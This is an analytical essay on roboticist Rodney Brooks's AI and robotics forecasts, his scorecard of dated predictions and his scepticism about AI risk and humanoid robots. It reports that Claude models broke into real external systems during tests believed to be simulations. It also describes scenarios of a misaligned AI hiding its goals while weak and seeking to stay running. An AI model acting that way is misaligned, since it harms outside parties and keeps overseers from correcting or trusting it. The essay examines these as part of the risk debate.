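The remaining three errors concern how technology changes the world, so Brooks could be wrong about them. One is ignoring Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's claim that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The US began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to help its forces place bombs precisely. The programme was nearly cancelled several times, and the military did not fully accept it until the early 2000s. GPS now helps synchronise the electricity grid and guides crop planting. Amara's law fits GPS well, but it does not specify how long the short run lasts, so it cannot be used to predict when a technology's effects will occur.

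Brooks used the term "Hollywood scenarios" for stories in which one invention arrives and everything else stays the same. In *Blade Runner*, for example, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call an almost perfect artificial human. Brooks thought AI pessimists made the same mistake, because by the time superintelligent machines existed, the world would already have had long experience with slightly less intelligent ones.

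The last error is expecting rapid deployment. Brooks had seen factories running Windows 3.0, which dates from 1990. Even new factories used a type of controller introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays, and engineers still programmed it as if it were a network of relays. On the day he wrote, Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain these controllers.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, he separated four processes that he thinks forecasters confuse:

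- research, which takes ten to twenty years or more to get from an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration;
- hype, which can spread in months and disappear as quickly;
- deployment at scale, which typically takes at least 20 years for software and longer for hardware;
- reshaping the economy, which takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment.

Neural networks began with a mathematical model of neurons in 1943 and only overtook other methods of labelling images in 2012. Once a technique works in the laboratory, a "gold rush" often follows, with major improvements every six months or so. People who see this assume everything else will move at the same pace.

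Brooks gives examples of how slowly new technology is deployed. In *Deployment at scale takes decades* (2025), he described a method for correcting a robot's map when it returns to a familiar place. He published it in 1985, and a French team invented it independently. The method took about thirty years to start becoming practical, and his current company depends on it. In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* (2025), he pointed out that the internet was supposed to switch to a new addressing system between 2001 and 2003, but more than half of its traffic still used the old one in 2024.

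Chatbots are the obvious counterexample. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on 29 September 2026. According to PPC Land, Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures overlap and cover different periods, so they can't be added together, but either one shows that software can reach a large share of humanity in about four years.

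Brooks could reply that the research took decades. That is true, but he defined deployment as the period between a well-engineered product and mass adoption, which excludes the research. A better reply is his remark that copying software costs nothing "if the machines already exist". Billions of people already had phones and internet connections, so chatbots did not have to wait for hardware. He was also thinking of businesses that have to reorganise their work around new software, which a person asking a chatbot for a recipe does not have to do. So the user figures refute the 20-year rule for consumer software, but they are weak evidence of how soon companies will change or whether AI will reshape the economy in less than 50 years.

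When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks accused him of the "this time is different" mistake and compared his outlook to expecting the return of Jesus. This was a poor answer, because past cases give a reason to expect slow change but cannot by themselves settle whether the pattern has changed, which is what the reader was asking about. Brooks had also picked his cases because they were slow.

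### Running out of steam

Brooks was more cautious in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, published on 8 November 2026. Steam engines started pumping water out of coal mines in 1712. Improved versions later powered factories, trains and ocean-going ships, and steam turbines began generating electricity in 1884. By about 1900, however, steam was no longer the best answer to new problems. It lost out to other power sources in cars and was unsuitable for aeroplanes.

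Brooks thinks that neural networks and reinforcement learning may likewise stop advancing, but he says nobody knows when, or how much they can achieve before then. He concludes that researchers should already be working on successors, since new technologies take decades to become practical.

This is hard to disagree with, partly because he sets no date. He was bolder in about 2018, when he told the writer Martin Ford, in an interview that Luckbox published, that something else would be "the hot thing" in ten years. The history of steam doesn't suggest that the end is near either, since people kept finding major new uses for it for almost two centuries. And if nobody knows how far current methods can go, they may get close to human-level AI or reach it, which matters a great deal for the argument about extinction.

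### Does a dangerous machine need bad intentions?

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking soon gave similar warnings. Brooks told everyone to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which he wrote for Rethink Robotics and which Robohub reprinted. He argued that a malevolent AI would need an intention to do harm and a deep understanding of people, and that deep learning provided neither. He suggested that the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot. It came out on schedule and circled a dirty patch until it no longer detected the sound of dirt in its suction system. But it had no concept of a house and couldn't tell a person from any other obstacle.

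Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that consciousness and malice were irrelevant. He worried about a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal. If the goal depends on only some of the things the machine can affect, it will often push the others to extremes when this helps it reach the goal. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between a factory and a town, and its only goal is to maximise the factory's output. If every unit of water adds to output, the machine will do best by giving the factory all 100 units and the town none. Russell added that a sufficiently capable machine would try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both would help it finish its task.

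Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, quoted this reply in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). He compared Bostrom's imagined machine to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov without wanting anything in the human sense. He also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software that nobody would call malicious.

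This decisively answers the argument from volition, and in 2017 Brooks shifted to a different one. The standard illustration of a misaligned goal is a machine that turns everything within reach into paper clips. Brooks said that no such machine could exist, because anything clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. It probably would, but it could understand that people object without giving their objections any weight. Being able to predict its opponent's every reply does not make a chess program play more gently. Brooks needs some reason to think that engineers who build a machine with this understanding will also succeed in making the machine act on it.

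In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests they had been told were simulations. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These incidents support Russell's claim that harm does not require malice, but they are not evidence that an AI could cause human extinction, or even that it could keep going once people tried to stop it.

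Brooks also objected to Russell's remedy, or a similar one, in which researchers would prove mathematically that an AI's goals matched human ones. He thought this hopeless for such large programs, and noted that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving theorems about them. Horses are stronger than people but have never been better at planning, the ability that worries Russell.

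### The argument from distance

In 2014 Brooks expected malevolent AI to take centuries. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. When Ford asked him when AGI would arrive, he guessed 2200. If he is right, there are better things to worry about now. He told Ford that his main concerns were privacy and the security of the digital systems that daily life depends on.

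Brooks supported his long timeline by citing a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, many of which had placed it 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were made. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". Sotala commented that this was an odd premise for a confident claim that human-level AI was too distant to worry about. If nobody knows when it will come, it could come late or soon.

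Bensinger made a similar point about flight. Given all the failed attempts, an informed person in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that anyone would build an aeroplane within 60 years. But they could not reasonably have said with confidence that aeroplanes were centuries away, since that would have required a good theory of how to build one.

Concern about AGI does not depend on thinking it is close. Bostrom thought surveys of AI experts gave too little weight to late dates. Bensinger argued for starting safety work early because safe AGI might take longer to develop than unsafe AGI. If AGI is 200 years away and safe AGI is 250 years away, the long wait is not much comfort. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent problems, but that safety measures will become necessary as AI approaches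 human-level generality.

In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, published in March 2023, Brooks repeated his advice from January that AI was not about to end the world, though he expected "lots of damaging misuse" of language models. He wondered whether he was just matching patterns, since being right to discount every earlier wave of hype did not guarantee he was right about this one. The worry is fair, because each earlier wave ended when a particular method reached its limits, and the failure of one method is weak evidence about the next. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In 2025 Brooks told Newsweek that it was astonishing how well language models generated language, and that few people would have believed it ten years earlier.

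### Would there be time to adapt?

Brooks's best argument is that we would have warning before dangerous machines arrived. Before any machine wanted to destroy us, there would be "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines", before those some really grumpy ones, and before those some merely annoying ones. People would adjust the machines and the world around them along the way. The argument has support outside robotics, for example in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023).

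Most technologies have developed this way, and engineers do learn from small accidents. But Bostrom gave two reasons why AI might be different. Once machines can do AI research, they could speed up their own improvement, leaving much less time between the annoying machines and the dangerous ones. And a machine with bad goals might cooperate while it was weak, because that was the best way to gain the freedom to pursue them later, so people would never encounter the grumpy machines.

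Brooks could fairly complain that the second possibility resembles his magic phone, since good behaviour would then not be evidence of anything. Researchers can partly answer this complaint by testing how models act when they appear to have a chance to misbehave unnoticed. His reliance on slow deployment also has problems. In 2017 he called the paper-clip machine a fantasy because people would be dealing with physical wiring in factories for decades. Such slow change gives some protection against a machine that has to take over factories, but much less against one that acts through computer networks.

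Warnings also help only if people heed them. A reader of the 2017 essay objected that one could dismiss global warming with similar arguments. Brooks replied that there was data on global warming but "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. The second claim is hard to reconcile with his view that human-level AI is possible in principle. Such a machine could presumably run faster than a brain, or in many copies, which alone would give it abilities no person has.

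### Who is worried

At a robotics event at MIT in July 2017, two days after Musk called for AI regulation, Brooks said that people who gave warnings like Musk's "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". Those who did knew how hard it was to make anything work as a product, he added, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. He suggested regulating the self-driving system in Musk's Teslas instead.

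This was untrue even then, because Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, had been giving warnings for years. Brooks himself, in an essay two months later, blamed the fear of misaligned goals on AI researchers who had found an interesting problem and promoted it as an urgent one.

It is much less true today. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated, so expertise does not settle the question.

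A distinguished record in AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster either. In 2016 Hinton predicted that radiology would be obsolete within five years (The Star, *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, 2025), but hospitals still employ radiologists. The study of 95 predictions that Brooks cited in 2014 found no difference between experts' predictions and everyone else's. If that is right, Brooks's experience of building robots is a good reason to listen to him about what today's robots can do, but a poor reason to accept his date for AGI.

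## His dated predictions and how they have turned out

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions*, a blog post with three tables of forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He attached years to the forecasts so that readers could hold him to them.

Brooks gives each prediction one of three labels. NET 2028 ("no earlier than") means something will not happen before 2028, and BY 2028 means it will happen by the end of that year. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He promised to review the list every January until then, and he marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

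In July 2026 he added a mid-year review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), and scored seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 early. That left 19 predictions open, none dated before 2030 and five marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). He had concluded in January that his predictions "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. For example, he was right that nobody would land cargo on Mars before 2026 and that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, but he now thinks both dates were far too hopeful.

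### Six predictions about AI and robots

The last column of this table shows how a strict outsider might score him.

| Prediction in 2018 | Brooks's score | Strict outside score |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over, BY 2020 | Accurate | Not shown: he cited coverage that called deep learning oversold |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, NET 2023, BY 2027 | Accurate: LLMs, in 2023 | Not yet: LLMs are deep learning |
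| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic | Wrong or partly right, depending on what counts as long-term context |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, NET 2028 | Accurate, called early | Almost certainly accurate, but open until the end of 2027 |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, NET 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Too pessimistic about the service, right so far about full autonomy |
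| A robot that can get around almost any US home, lab demonstration NET 2026 | Accurate | Probably accurate, but he excluded some robots that his wording allowed |

Brooks's scores on deep learning are his most generous. He had predicted only that the press would declare the era of deep learning over. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, reproduced his earlier comments on this prediction. In January 2020 he thought the press was close to making that declaration. A year later he noted that some outlets, including The Economist, had accepted that deep learning had been oversold, and concluded, "So we are there." That coverage made a weaker claim than the one he had predicted, because a method can be oversold and still have its greatest successes ahead of it, as deep learning did.

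Brooks applied a stricter standard to the "next big thing" in AI before he named one. In January 2022 he saw two or three candidates but rejected them all because they came out of deep learning, and concluded that there was "still no completely new 'next big thing'". A year later he noted that many people favoured neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbols. In January 2024 he announced that the next big thing had arrived in 2023 and was LLMs. As he explains, LLMs are deep neural networks, so they don't meet the standard he had applied two years earlier. He correctly predicted that the key paper already existed, since Google researchers had published the design behind LLMs in June 2017. He also deserves some credit for expecting a major change at about that time, although the change came within deep learning.

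Brooks may have judged his prediction about the conversational agent too harshly. He counted it as a miss because LLMs lack a proper memory of past events and do not keep learning. But by 2025, commercial chatbots could save facts from one conversation and use them in another, which a lenient judge might accept as long-term context.

Brooks's 2018 prediction about home robots required only that a robot find its way around steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. In January 2026 he said that small four-legged robots did not count. He argued that their fast-moving legs are unsafe near children and that they can do nothing useful except scramble about. Those are good reasons not to buy one, but they don't show that the robots fail to navigate a home. His remark that four-legged robots still slip and cannot open doors is a better argument.

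### Waymo and its human helpers

The most disputed score concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company that began inside Google. Its cars, which have nobody in the driver's seat, provided 4 million rides in 2024. Brooks (2025) acknowledged that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of marking himself as too pessimistic. It covers cases in which a technology seems to have arrived but people still do part of the work.

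Waymo depends on people. Passengers can call an agent from the car, and remote staff advise a car that gets stuck, for example by telling it to pull around a parked truck. Gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do that a backlog built up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks thinks this dependence on people matters because the business case for robotaxis was that nobody would have to pay a driver.

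Brooks contrasts Waymo with his own company's warehouse robots, which work without remote operators. His robots have an advantage in this comparison, since nearby workers can grab one and redirect it, and a warehouse is much easier to manage than a city.

Some readers accused Brooks of moving the goalposts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of that year's review, one commenter complained that his standard was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. But in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) reprinted a comment from January 2019 in which he had said that "driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". This partly clears him, because he ruled out remote drivers years before Waymo's success in San Francisco, though a year after making the prediction.

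Brooks does not apply this standard consistently. In July 2026 he decided that services like Waymo's would count as driverless for the prediction about 50 cities. Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. It had also stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Relaxing the definition was therefore unlikely to make that prediction fail. If he relaxed it for the 2032 prediction as well, his only defence would be that Waymo chooses the exact pick-up spot and rarely drops him at his own house. His count of open predictions also seems to omit the 2032 prediction, although that date is still years away.

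### How much the record is worth

A NET ("no earlier than") prediction can fail only if the technology arrives before the stated date. Someone who wrote "NET 2100" beside everything would have a nearly perfect score, so a correct NET prediction means little unless other people expected the technology sooner.

Suppose Brooks gives an event a 10% chance of happening before 2028 and a rival gives it 80%. If it does not happen, Brooks had assigned that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the rival 0.2, so the evidence favours Brooks by 4.5 to 1. If the rival had also been doubtful and given the event a 20% chance, the ratio would be 0.9 to 0.8, which is hardly evidence at all. (The numbers are illustrative.)

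Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen of them had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. He was right to doubt them, though people called him a pessimist for it at the time.

His BY predictions, which fail if the event comes late, have done less well. One of them, that academics would start grumbling about the limits of deep learning by 2017, had already come true when he published it. By his own account, the conversational agent he predicted did not arrive by its date, and two of his four BY predictions about spaceflight also failed. He also expects to be wrong that a city will ban human drivers from a large area by 2031.

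Brooks sometimes treats his NET ("no earlier than") dates as estimates as well as lower bounds. In July 2026 he wrote that his dates for home robots on sale, NET 2030 for an expensive one and NET 2035 for an affordable one, were "in real danger" because no laboratory had demonstrated such a robot. Slow progress can only make a NET prediction safer, so he evidently also thought of these as roughly the years when the robots would arrive. Judged that way, many of the dates he has marked as accurate were too early. His record is therefore good evidence that he can recognise an inflated promise, but much weaker evidence that he can predict when something will happen.

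Judging predictions before their dates arrive adds a small risk of error for no real gain, although the early judgements look safe. Two of them concern Brooks's predictions that robots would not help elderly people with several physical tasks, or carry a parcel from a van into a house, before 2028. He says that nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of the elder-care tasks or plausibly demonstrated the delivery.

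It would be more useful for someone other than Brooks to grade the predictions, but there seems to be no systematic independent grading. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion suggested moving the list to a public forecasting platform. Brooks says he has never changed the wording of his predictions, but there is at least one discrepancy: his 2021 review dates the first restricted driverless taxi service to no earlier than 2022, while later reviews say no earlier than 2021. This is probably a copying error and does not affect his score.

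Still, few forecasters expose themselves to this much checking. Brooks has left his old comments online, including the embarrassing ones, and regularly admits that he believed too much hype. He has also admitted to being too pessimistic. He predicted that it would take venture capitalists until 2021 at the earliest to see through companies offering little more than deep learning, and later called this "stupid of me" because many already had.

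### The next ten years

In March 2025 Brooks made five more predictions, which run to 1 January 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects successful quantum computers to simulate physical systems rather than do general computing. He thinks Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the US, and that profits will depend on how often humans have to intervene. He also expects several promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner by 2036. The other two predictions are about humanoid robots and LLMs.

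These predictions will be harder to score than the 2018 list. For example, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands". In January 2026 he added that it might improve markedly and still be pathetic. Because he specifies no task or speed, he could defend that verdict for almost any robot less dexterous than a person.

### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

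Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to train humanoid robots largely on video of people using their hands, much as LLMs learned from text. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Brooks argues that such video is the wrong data.

Speech recognition, image labelling and LLMs learn from data that engineers have first put into a suitable form. Speech systems typically cut sound into short frames and separate it into frequency bands, using techniques from the telephone industry. Image systems keep neighbouring pixels together and have a structure that lets them recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. LLMs receive text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and playing back touch, and video doesn't capture touch at all.

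To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

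The videos show that someone who has always relied on touch does badly without it, but not that a machine could never learn the task using other senses. When a reader made this objection, Brooks replied that he was ruling out only the use of ordinary cameras alone, not other sensors. His argument is therefore about a training method, and much of it would not apply to a company that added good touch sensors. He mentions an MIT group that is already collecting touch data with a robot hand attached to a person's glove.

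Another reader pointed out that sceptics used to say a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to, but LLMs did. Brooks, who proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, concedes in the essay that LLMs have none of the grounding in the real world that everyone had expected them to need. This large concession should make him less confident about what robots cannot learn from video. In his favour, the same reader suggested that dexterity differs from language because there is no internet-sized collection of data on it, and because mistakes are less forgivable in the physical world than in text.

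Brooks also thinks the companies are trying to teach robots the wrong thing. The usual method is to train a robot to choose an action based on what its sensors detect at each moment. People seem instead to follow a plan of smaller tasks, adjusting it according to what they feel. He wonders whether a finite state machine, the building block of his 1986 robots, could represent such a plan.

### Falls, and what humanoids do now

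His argument about safety is simpler. A humanoid robot uses powerful motors to keep its balance, and if it falls anyway, its fast-moving metal legs can injure someone. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by 2³ = 8, and Brooks says the energy needed to move it grows at least as much. The energy released in a fall grows 16-fold, because the robot's centre of mass also has twice as far to fall. Experience with small humanoids is therefore a poor guide to the safety of full-sized ones, and Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized robot when it walks.

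He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasted this with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved. Companies have invested heavily on the assumption that Huang is right. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) noted that Tesla was mothballing some electric car models to make way for its humanoid, Optimus.

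The best challenge to Brooks comes from Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics. In January 2026 Brooks listed 12 reasons to disbelieve the industry, among them that humanoids had done no practical work, could not get up after a fall and could not recharge themselves. Hurst replied the next day that his company's robot, Digit, could do all three. It had moved more than 140,000 storage containers under a paid contract. Brooks published the reply in full, and it refutes his sweeping claims about what humanoids can do.

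But Hurst agreed with much of the rest. Digit uses grippers instead of humanlike hands, works apart from people and is meant to sit down before anyone can touch it. Hurst expected humanoids to take a decade or more to reach homes, and said that no existing robot hand was even physically capable of human dexterity. Digit's contract shows that a two-legged robot can earn money by lifting containers, but that is far from replacing a person at any manual job. In July 2026 Brooks still dismissed the videos of humanoids in homes as theatre, filmed in tidy sets with wide walkways and no people around.

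Brooks has money at stake in this argument because Robust.AI sells wheeled robots to warehouses. He says potential investors have asked why they should fund it if humanoids are about to take over. He also knows the subject unusually well. His MIT group began building a humanoid called Cog in 1992, and Rethink Robotics sold thousands of Baxters and Sawyers, which had humanlike upper bodies but no legs. One Sawyer ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory. His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims about competitors, as Hurst did, but it doesn't affect the physics of a fall.

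### Do language models only sound right?

Brooks thinks LLMs produce "something that sounds like an answer" rather than answering a question directly. A false statement can therefore be as fluent as a true one. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt a program for new Apple chips, it gave him detailed instructions involving nonexistent library functions. He had expected the novelty to wear off. In January 2023 he predicted that LLMs "may find a niche" but that people would struggle to build real systems with them.

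That forecast has failed, and 2026 brought much stronger evidence against it than the number of users. In November, AI was used to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof has to be correct, not just sound like an answer. On 20 November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

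Brooks can point out that mathematics and software are unusually easy to check. His prediction for the decade is that LLMs will need "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", and a program that rejects faulty proofs or code is such a mechanism. In January 2026 he had already cited coding assistants as an example of real progress.

But checking is not enough on its own. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt, a thousand independent attempts give it about a 63% chance of producing at least one. If its chance is one in a trillion, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, however good the checker. A checker helps only if the model is already good enough at finding answers. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, where this defence is weaker.

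The other half of his prediction is that the key to useful LLMs will be their ability to explain which data led to which outputs. Brooks counts the links in Google's Gemini as a step in this direction. A link lets a reader check a claim, but it does not show which training data led the model to make it. More than a billion people already use chatbots without that explanation, so wide use has not depended on it. It could still prove necessary in medicine or law, where a plausible-sounding mistake can do serious harm.
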